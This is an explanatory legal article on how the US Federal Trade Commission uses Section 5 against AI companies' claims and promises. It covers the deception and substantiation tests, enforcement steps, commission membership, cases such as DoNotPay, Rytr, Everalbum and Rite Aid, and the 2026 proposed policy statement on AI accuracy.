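# The FTC's position on holding AI companies to their public promises under Section 5

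## What Section 5 prohibits and how the FTC enforces it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal law against misleading and anticompetitive business conduct. Its main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". AI companies make many public statements that no AI statute requires, about how accurate a product is, what happens to users' data, or how they will test a dangerous model before release. The FTC's position is that Section 5 applies to AI companies as it does to any other seller, so these statements can still be legally binding. Its staff argued this in posts in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 the agency opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers.

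Congress passed the Act in 1914 and added the words about unfair or deceptive practices in 1938. *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (Averitt, 2024) recounts that the drafters deliberately kept the language broad because if they listed twenty unfair practices, somebody would invent another. To balance this breadth, they gave the agency weak remedies. The law covers most for-profit businesses, including software companies, but exempts banks, airlines and a few others.

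### Deception

The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to a House committee, set out the FTC's test for deception, drawing together decades of earlier decisions. The test has three parts. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

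A company can violate Section 5 without intending to deceive anyone. The Commission asks whether a statement is likely to mislead, and it need not show that anyone was actually deceived. A false accuracy figure therefore exposes a company even if the executive who stated it sincerely believed it. Intent and knowledge can still make the FTC's case easier. If the company intended a particular reading of its advertisement, the Commission presumes that reading is reasonable, and if the company knew or should have known that a claim was false, the Commission presumes that the claim mattered to buyers.

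An express claim states its message directly, while an implied claim is a message that reasonable consumers take from a statement without the seller stating it. The Commission can often identify an implied claim by reading the whole document. Listerine's label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the Commission concluded that the label promised help against colds. If the meaning is still unclear from the document, the Commission needs outside evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion, consumer testimony or consumer tests of the advertisement. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers thought the goods were handmade Alaskan work.

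A reading of a seller's claim can be reasonable if a significant minority of reasonable consumers share it, even if it is not the most common one. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The Commission does not protect people from every misunderstanding, and its stock example is the customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It considers the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. It also considers the audience, and judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. An AI developer that sells to both hospitals and teenagers may therefore have to defend the same sentence as each group would reasonably understand it.

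The claims that the Commission presumes are material include express claims, claims that significantly involve health or safety, and, depending on the facts, claims about central features such as a product's purpose, effectiveness or cost. For safety claims, it cited a case against the tire maker Firestone, where the danger fell first on the people who bought the tires. The company may offer evidence to rebut the presumption. For other claims, the Commission may need evidence of materiality, such as a survey or proof that buyers pay more for a product with the advertised feature. If a claim is material, the FTC treats injury as likely. Lesley Fair, an FTC staff lawyer, noted in an outline of advertising law (Fair 2019) that the Commission need not prove actual injury.

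Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, and the Commission generally does not challenge it. Context can change that. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" lost its puffery defense because the phrase lent credence to the grossly exaggerated claims around it. The Commission also tends not to challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It may act if the speaker does not sincerely hold the opinion or misstates its basis, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It generally treats expert opinion as fact. This creates considerable legal risk for AI companies, since their own researchers are often the only experts who have examined an unreleased model.

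Promises about the future are harder to judge, because a company can make one sincerely and break it a year later. The 1983 statement covers some of these promises. It lists failure to perform promised services and failure to honor warranties among the practices condemned in earlier decisions, and it cites a seller that broke its guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery. In such cases, the promise was part of what the customer had bought. The statement gives no comparable example of a general commitment to the public.

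### Substantiation

The FTC does not always have to prove a claim false. In a 1984 policy statement, it reaffirmed that advertisers need a reasonable basis for their objective claims before they publish them. A company that states a fact about its product implies that it has grounds for the statement, so it deceives customers if it has none. When an advertisement refers to particular support, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects the company to have at least that support. The FTC tells trainees in its slides on advertising review that the duty also covers implied claims. A test that the company runs after publication does not satisfy the duty.

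### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without a misleading statement. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a practice is unfair if it substantially injures consumers or is likely to, they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. All three conditions must hold, so harm alone does not make a product unlawful. The FTC adopted these tests in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote them into the Act.

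Averitt also argues that because Section 5 exists to keep markets working for buyers and sellers, the FTC cannot use it directly to pursue other social or political goals. The Commission has not adopted Averitt's draft, and the courts ultimately decide what "unfair" means.

Suppose a company sells an app that identifies wild mushrooms from a photograph. Calling it "the smartest friend you can take into the woods" is puffery. Advertising that "tests show it catches 99% of poisonous species" is an express claim about safety, so the FTC can presume that it is material. If the tests showed 80%, the claim is deceptive. If the company ran no tests, the claim lacks substantiation, even if the app later proves to be that accurate.

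Suppose instead that the company advertises none of this. It learns that an update has caused the app to label death caps as edible, but it leaves the app running for a month to avoid delaying another product. Users fall ill. They had no practical way to spot the error, and nobody but the company benefited from keeping the app running. The FTC could call that unfair without identifying a false statement. It might also allege deception, since in its view anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose.

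### From investigation to penalty

According to the FTC's overview of its enforcement powers (2025), a consumer protection case can begin with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. Issuing a demand does not mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law. The recipient can petition the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Investigations are ordinarily secret, although the FTC may confirm one that the company has disclosed in a press release or public filing.

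If the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company has violated Section 5, and considers a case in the public interest, it can issue a complaint. Many companies settle at this point by signing a consent agreement, in which they give up their right to judicial review without admitting liability. The Commission then opens the proposed order to public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final.

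A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal to the Commission, and a company that loses there can take the case to a federal court of appeals. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires that court to accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC can also bypass this process and ask a federal district court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act.

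In either forum, the agency mainly wins an order about the company's future conduct. The company faces civil penalties only if it later disobeys a final Commission order. The statute sets these at up to $10,000 per violation, and the FTC adjusts that maximum for inflation every year. Each day of continuing disobedience counts as a separate violation.

A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty, and Congress intended this. Businesses cannot always know in advance what the Commission will find unfair or deceptive. Averitt cites Senator Newlands, the principal sponsor of the 1914 Act, who explained that the Act left out "extreme penalties" because the duties under it would keep evolving. The FTC can, however, seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its trade regulation rules, which define specific practices as unfair or deceptive. It can also seek them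 from a company that knew the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a case against someone else, provided that case was litigated and did not end in a consent order.

For decades the FTC partly made up for the lack of penalties by asking district courts to order refunds alongside injunctions under Section 13(b). The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) lets courts grant injunctions but not order companies to repay customers or surrender their gains.

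Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds, but the process is longer. Unless the company broke a trade regulation rule, the FTC must first obtain a final administrative order and wait for any appeals to end. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". If no specific rule applies, an AI company that breaks a public promise therefore risks little at first beyond an order and whatever it agrees to pay in a settlement, though its financial risk rises sharply once it is under that order.

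### How much each kind of FTC text counts

The FTC has set out its views on AI in texts of very unequal authority. From weakest to strongest, they rank as follows.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff post | FTC employees, without a vote of the commissioners | Binds nobody |
| Chair's speech | One commissioner | Binds nobody, but indicates which cases the agency may bring |
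| Commission policy statement | A majority of the commissioners voting | Explains how the Commission intends to apply existing law |
| Consent order | The Commission and the company that signed | Binds that company, with penalties for breach |
| Court judgment | A judge or panel of judges | Binds the parties; an appellate ruling also guides later cases |

FTC staff are careful to distinguish their own views from the Commission's. *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (Fair, 2000), a staff outline, opens with a notice that it "does not represent the views of the Federal Trade Commission". A policy statement carries more weight because the commissioners vote on it, and it can gain authority if courts rely on it. The Commission adopted the 1983 statement over two dissents, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval nine years later in *Kraft v. FTC*.

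The FTC's newest text on AI is a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological ends. The Commission voted 2-0 in the summer of 2026 to seek comment on it. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that the proposal is not a rule and creates no new legal obligations by itself.

A consent order is legally binding, but only on the company that agreed to it. It shows what the Commission alleged and what the company would accept, but no court has tested the legal theory behind it. The Commission can also reopen an order and set it aside if the facts or the law have changed, or if it decides that the public interest requires it.

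### Who sits on the Commission

By law the Commission has five seats, and one party may hold at most three. In early December 2026 the only commissioners were two Republicans, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador. *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* (Keith, 2026) reports that in September Meador accused Khan, who chaired the agency when staff wrote the 2023 posts, of putting personal and political priorities ahead of its competition mission. President Trump has nominated a third Republican, Chris Mufarrige, who leads the FTC's consumer protection work. The Senate scheduled his hearing for December 1, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

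The FTC has no Democratic commissioners. President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on March 18, 2025, according to Ballotpedia. Slaughter sued, relying on a provision that let a president remove commissioners only for cause, and on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided against her, 6–3, and overruled the 1935 case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to control the people who exercise that power.

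The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the agency released its proposed AI statement within days of the ruling and that the text closely follows the administration's AI agenda. The legal tests for deception and unfairness have not changed, but a president who objects to a case against an AI company can remove the commissioners who would vote to bring it.

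## Claims about what an AI product can do

The FTC's most straightforward AI cases involve products that do less than their sellers advertised. Its staff warned about such claims on February 27, 2023, in Michael Atleson's *Keep your AI claims in check* (2023), a post on the agency's business blog. Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices, called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that some advertisers would inevitably abuse. He told companies to expect four questions about their AI products:

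- Are you exaggerating what the product can do? A performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.
- Are you promising that it works better than a product without AI? That takes proof too, and a company that cannot obtain the proof should not make the claim.
- Are you aware of the risks? A company needs to know the reasonably foreseeable risks and effects of its product before putting it on the market.
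- Does the product use AI at all? Using an AI tool during development does not make the result an AI product, and FTC technologists can look inside to check.

The question about risk goes beyond advertising. Atleson wrote that if a product fails or gives biased results, the seller cannot simply blame the outside developer who supplied the technology, or say that the system is a "black box" it did not know how to test. The law firm Cooley took this to mean that sellers should evaluate a product enough to establish that it will perform as described and will not produce harmfully biased results. Atleson did not tie the duty to either deception or unfairness, and as a staff post, his text is not binding. The advice on performance claims had a firmer legal basis because it applied the FTC's long-standing substantiation rule to a new kind of product.

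### DoNotPay

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Its announcement (2024) quoted Khan as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the cases were against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which allegedly took large sums from customers by promising easy income from online stores run with AI. The other two, against DoNotPay and Rytr, raised harder questions about what an AI company owes the public.

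DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point charging $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised that users could sue anyone "at the press of a button" and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". Its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a quotation that compared the robot favorably with human lawyers, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people publish their own work.

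The complaint centered on DoNotPay's lack of testing. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice the service produced, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service combined a language model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT, none of them trained on a comprehensive, current collection of US law. A user who wanted to sue for assault could enter only a short phrase about the incident. If the user added more, the chatbot gave a stock reply about personal settings, then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

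The first of the FTC's two counts against DoNotPay covered the claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, which the FTC called false, misleading or unsubstantiated. This wording made the case easier to prove, since the FTC could win by showing that DoNotPay had no reasonable basis for the claim, without comparing its documents with a lawyer's. Puffery was also a weak defense. "Robot lawyer" alone might pass as a joke, but DoNotPay had surrounded the phrase with specific statements about contracts, court filings and deadlines. The second count covered claims that the FTC considered simply false. DoNotPay said it could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, and it advertised documents that the service did not offer at the time.

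In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the "robot lawyer" description, but the company kept using it. The FTC recounted this in its complaint but did not charge it as a separate violation. Both counts concern what DoNotPay told customers about the service.

DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Commission approved the final order 5–0 on January 16, 2025. Under the settlement, DoNotPay must pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence, but the order does not stop it from selling automated legal help.

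Ferguson (2024), then a commissioner in the minority, said in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he was "happy to vote for this complaint" because it held an AI company to the same standard of honesty as any other business. He also said that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. He doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company either built a system that gave accurate legal advice or honestly advertised a less capable one.

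### The dispute over Rytr

The Commission split 3–2 over Rytr on the day it voted unanimously against DoNotPay. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that drafted more than 40 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and song lyrics. One feature, which the company had stopped offering by the time the FTC announced the case, wrote product reviews from a few keywords. The FTC alleged that customers could use this feature to deceive other people. It did not accuse Rytr of making false statements about its service.

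The majority alleged both deception and unfairness under Section 5. It alleged deception because Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The draft reviews contained specific details that the user had not supplied, so a user who posted one unchanged would almost certainly be publishing a false review. Twenty-four customers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. The majority alleged unfairness on the grounds that a flood of fake reviews would injure shoppers and honest competitors, while the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews.

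Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Ferguson dissented, and each joined the other's opinion. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) reproduces both opinions. On the unfairness charge, Holyoak considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read a made-up line about shedding, realize that their own dog now sheds more, and correct the draft to say so. She also objected to the settlement itself, arguing that the FTC should not use settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, since other companies read them and change their behavior.

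Ferguson disputed the deception charge, tracing the theory behind it to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). In that case, the Supreme Court held a manufacturer responsible for falsely labeling clothing as wool, even though the shops it supplied knew the truth and only their customers were misled. Later cases applied the theory to makers of punchboards for illegal lotteries and to organizers of pyramid schemes who wrote false claims for others to repeat. Ferguson thought these precedents did not cover Rytr, because its tool had honest uses and the company had written no false claims. On the majority's theory, he wrote, the FTC could equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

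He might have supported the case if Rytr's feature had had no legitimate use. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require the FTC to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to violate Section 5. The majority's best evidence on this point was the number of drafts. A customer who generates 10,000 reviews is probably not describing personal experience, and a company that sees those figures has some reason to be suspicious. But the complaint did not connect the figures to anything Rytr knew about how customers used the drafts.

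The dissenters' view prevailed after the Commission's membership changed. The order became final in December 2024. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC set it aside on December 22, 2025, in its first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Only Ferguson, by then chairman, and Meador were listed as commissioners. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the facts in the complaint did not amount to deception or unfairness, and that a ban without a violation burdened innovation while protecting nobody. Rytr consented to the change.

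When the Commission set aside the Rytr order, it left the DoNotPay order in place and cited that case as an example of those it would continue to bring against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Democratic and Republican commissioners therefore agreed that an AI company is liable for its own false claims, but disagreed about when it is liable for supplying a tool that others misuse. Even under Ferguson's approach, a developer could be charged if it kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was using its model to run a fake-review business. No court has decided whether the original Rytr theory was right.

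### Performance claims under both administrations

Three other cases show that the change of administration had little effect on how the FTC treats ordinary performance claims. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) groups these cases with DoNotPay as examples of settled deception law. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021.

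Evolv Technologies, which sells AI security scanners to schools and other venues, advertised that the scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In November 2024, under Khan, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student, and had raised alarms over harmless belongings. Evolv settled through a stipulated court order.

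IntelliVision claimed to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces and to have eliminated racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people and that the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias. The Commission's order is dated January 8, 2025, less than two weeks before Ferguson became chairman.

Under Ferguson, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The complaint cited independent tests that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Atleson had described this problem of performance claims that hold only under certain conditions two years earlier. The order followed on August 21, 2025.

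All three companies settled, so the figures remain the FTC's allegations. Under both chairs, the FTC identified a specific statement by a company and compared it with what its product did or with the evidence the company had.

### The 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The proposed policy statement of July 1, 2026, departs from that method by starting with a promise that the whole AI industry has supposedly made. The draft responds to President Trump's December 2025 order that the FTC address state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs.

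According to the draft, as Sayyed quotes it, AI companies have told consumers that their products "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. The FTC infers much of this from advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It adds that people accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. It concludes that users reasonably expect answers free of hidden aims, so a company that secretly steers its model toward another objective may deceive them.

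A company's motive does not matter under this theory, so complying with a state law is no defense. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI Act, which it believes pressures companies to distort answers to avoid liability for discriminatory effects. It contends that Section 5 overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

A company can avoid misleading consumers by disclosing what its model is designed to do. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it is prioritizing objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The more a disclosure contradicts what users expect, the more prominent and persistent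 it must be.

The FTC treats hallucinations, the false answers that models produce because of technical limits, differently from deliberate steering. Hallucinations do not in themselves raise a Section 5 issue, but a company could still deceive customers by misstating how often they occur. If a developer advertised that its chatbot invents facts in fewer than 1% of answers, the FTC could ask for the tests behind that number, as it did with Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

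Sayyed agrees with parts of the proposal, including its treatment of motive, disclaimers and hallucinations. He mainly objects that the FTC assumes what its own 1983 policy statement requires it to establish. He argues that most of the quoted slogans are puffery, and that if the FTC thinks consumers take a precise promise from them, it needs outside evidence about each company's statements. The comparison with DoNotPay supports him. That company had made detailed claims about legal work that gave its slogan a definite meaning, whereas "an expert in your pocket" includes no information about how a developer chose its training objectives.

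He also finds no evidence of what consumers believe. The figure on unchecked answers may show that people rely on chatbots, but they could rely on them while expecting a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes in the draft that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that this often matches consumers' expectations, but it gives no workable test for deciding which undisclosed objectives are deceptive.

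Sayyed thinks the FTC has presumed too much about materiality. The FTC could reply that accuracy is central to a chatbot's performance. Sayyed accepts the presumption for genuine performance claims but would not extend it to a promise that the FTC has inferred for an entire industry. He allows that consumers may well care about hidden steering, but he thinks the FTC should have to show that they do, particularly if the steering affects only some answers on contested subjects.

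The proposal also treats similar design choices differently. Its examples of deceptive steering involve goals such as "equity" and avoiding discriminatory effects, while a footnote exempts certain refusals to produce content and limits for cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal can frustrate a user's request as much as an undisclosed political aim. Without evidence that consumers expect one and not the other, he would require companies to disclose both or neither. He asks the FTC to state that safety training, and refusals consistent with a company's disclosed policies, do not violate Section 5.

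Several critics see the FTC's draft AI policy as a threat to free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and urge the FTC to withdraw the draft. The foundation filed joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. Keith Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. He adds that the FTC has not identified any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

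Sayyed is more cautious about how far the First Amendment reaches. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a private party's choices about selecting and arranging content as expression, but it did not decide whether training an AI model involves the same kind of choice. He thinks the FTC could lawfully require a factual description of a system's objectives, but would face First Amendment problems if it made companies describe their own design decisions as ideological or appeared to be policing one political viewpoint. The First Amendment does not shield fraud, so it would not protect a false accuracy figure like the one alleged against Workado.

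Ferguson raised similar concerns in his Rytr dissent. He objected that the FTC could not point to one deceptive review, warned of the danger to free speech and urged his colleagues not to "bend the law to get at AI". The FTC did not allege that Rytr had made a misstatement, whereas the 2026 theory at least starts from companies' own marketing. But this difference helps the FTC less the more loosely it reads that marketing.

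The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Sayyed notes that even if the FTC issues a final version, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) means judges would interpret Section 5 without deferring to the Commission's view.

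## Privacy promises and the duty to prevent harm

Unlike an accuracy claim, which is true or false when a company makes it, a privacy promise covers what the company will do later with information it already holds. Companies are more tempted to break that promise as the information becomes more valuable, and AI gives them a new reason to do so because they can use customers' data to train models. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Commissioner Rohit Chopra referred to "scores of settlements" over personal data in a January 2021 statement printed with the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021).

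### The January 2024 post

On January 9, 2024, FTC staff published a post about "model-as-a-service" companies, which develop AI models and sell other businesses access to them. A bank that uses such a model to run its customer service chatbot may give the developer internal documents and its own customers' details, and the developer may be able to infer the bank's size and growth from its usage. In the FTC staff's view, developers' constant need for new data creates a conflict between their business interests and their duty to protect what customers give them.

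Staff warned that a developer may be liable if it promises not to train on customers' data and then does so, whether directly or through a workaround. The promise counts "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", so a line in an advertisement or an online marketplace can matter as much as the terms of service. The footnote to that statement cites only Atleson's 2023 post, which is also staff guidance, but the cases that follow support it better. The FTC acted against GoodRx and BetterHelp for disclosing people's data for targeted advertising. GoodRx had made its assurances in a privacy policy, and BetterHelp had made them during registration. Both cases involved individual consumers, but staff extended the reasoning to small businesses and large corporate customers.

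FTC staff also warned that omitting a material fact can be as serious as making a false statement. If a developer advertises that it never sells customers' data but does not mention that it trains on every conversation, the claim is true, but the FTC could argue that customers would have chosen differently had they known about the training.

The post also linked privacy to competition law. A company that wins customers with false promises gains an advantage over honest rivals. A company that exploits a business customer's sensitive information might also violate the separate ban on unfair methods of competition. Staff cited an FTC comment to the Copyright Office and a Commission policy statement for this argument, but no case.

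The most serious consequence FTC staff described was having to delete the model itself. In earlier cases, the FTC had made companies delete models and algorithms built wholly or partly with unlawfully obtained data. Staff cited the 2023 case against Amazon over children's Alexa recordings, though that case also relied on a separate children's privacy law. For an AI developer, deleting a model could cost far more than refunding customers.

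### Changing the terms afterward

A developer might try to avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. FTC staff addressed this in a second post on February 13, 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024). They wrote that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (extracts reproduced in The Trichordist, *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies*, 2025).

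FTC staff argued that a business that collects data under one set of commitments cannot later "unilaterally renege" on them (Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). They relied on a 2004 case against Gateway Learning and a 2023 case against 1Health, a genetic testing company. The FTC had accused 1Health of expanding the kinds of third parties with which it could share personal data, without notifying customers or getting their consent.

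Companies can still change their policies. People who sign up after a clearly announced change know the new terms, but existing customers handed over their data under the old ones. The January post called for companies to give existing customers clear and conspicuous notice and get their "affirmative express consent" before putting their data to a new use. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described the February warning as already late, pointing to an update Google had made in July 2023.

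### Everalbum

The January post's example of a deceptive omission was Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. The case also shows how a broken promise can lead the FTC to order a company to delete a model.

About 12 million people had installed Everalbum's photo app, Ever. In February 2017, the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and turned on face recognition for every mobile user. A help article published in July 2018 told users that when face recognition was on, "you are letting us know that it's ok". This implied that the feature stayed off until a user turned it on, which was true only in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union. Everyone else had face recognition on by default and could not turn it off until April 2019. The FTC charged this as a misrepresentation, although its staff later described it as an omission, which leads to the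 same result under the deception test.

Everalbum also told customers that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos and videos. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts, but the company kept all their photos and videos until at least October 2019.

Meanwhile, Everalbum was building its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to make four datasets. It discarded the technology it developed from the first two and submitted the results of the third to a federal laboratory for accuracy testing. It used the technology from the fourth in Ever and in Paravision, a business that sold face recognition for purposes such as security and access control.

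The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the numerical face data of users who had not expressly consented to its creation, along with any model developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. It also had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The order lasts 20 years. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no penalty.

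The Commission, then under the Republican chairman Joseph Simons, voted 5–0 to propose the settlement. It later voted 4–0 to make it final. Rebecca Slaughter, by then acting chair, compared deleting the models to making a company give up money earned through deceptive marketing, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly used data.

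The dates in the complaint show a weaker link between the violation and the deleted models than Chopra's phrase suggests. The help article was misleading from July 2018 to April 2019, but Everalbum compiled three datasets before that period and a fourth after it. It excluded deactivated accounts from all four. For the fourth, it used only the photos of people who had turned face recognition on. The on-screen message had asked those people whether Ever could create albums of them and their friends, not whether it could use their photos to train a security product. But neither count charged Everalbum with training on photos without permission. A court might have required a closer link, but Everalbum settled, so no court considered the question.

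### Lina Khan's statements

Khan became chair in June 2021 and kept model deletion among the FTC's remedies. In April 2023, she and officials from three other federal agencies issued a joint statement that existing laws apply to automated systems. The following month, she argued in a *New York Times* essay that AI tools, though new, were not exempt from existing rules.

The FTC chair gave more detail at the agency's Tech Summit on January 25, 2024. In remarks published by the FTC, she said that refining an algorithm "cannot come at the expense of people's privacy or security" and that the agency would continue to require companies to delete models trained on unlawfully acquired data. She cited the January staff post as a warning to companies that deceive users about data collection or deceptively change their terms. Citing the post showed that she agreed with it but did not make it binding.

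Khan also wanted liability to follow "capability and control". Her example was illegal robocalls, where the FTC had pursued both the telemarketers and the internet phone providers that carried the calls. The majority applied similar reasoning in the Rytr case eight months later.

In April 2024, FTC Chair Lina Khan told an antitrust conference that there was no AI exemption from the laws on collusion, monopolization or fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Not 'Dazzled' by AI Companies' Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*. She repeated the point in September when announcing Operation AI Comply.

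Khan claimed that AI companies must obey the same laws as other businesses, but that does not settle whether those laws make all their public promises enforceable. Her published Tech Summit remarks did not address developers' safety pledges about testing, securing or withholding dangerous models. Her examples concerned data, competition, fraud and surveillance, and none of the September cases involved a safety pledge.

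### Rite Aid

One of Khan's examples at the summit was Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's case did not depend on any promise Rite Aid had made about AI.

The complaint that the FTC (2023) filed on December 19 describes a Rite Aid watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. The company told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the photos they added were blurry or badly lit. Store cameras captured the faces of people who came in, and software compared them with the watchlist. If the confidence score for a possible match passed a set threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The alerts generally omitted the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Most entries included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the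 police if they refused.

Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the list. One entry triggered more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Another, created in the Bronx, triggered over 1,000 alerts in a few months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Distance alone does not prove that an alert was wrong, and the FTC gave no overall error rate. Rite Aid could not calculate one because employees had not recorded an outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

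Employees acted on these alerts. They followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of others. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photo of what they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores using the system were in areas where they were not.

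The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neglected basic precautions:

- It did not ask its vendors for accuracy tests, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification.
- It did not measure the rate of false matches during its pilot or after the full launch.
- It ignored its own standards for photo quality and kept entries that repeatedly caused false alerts.
- It gave employees little or no training on false matches.

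An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

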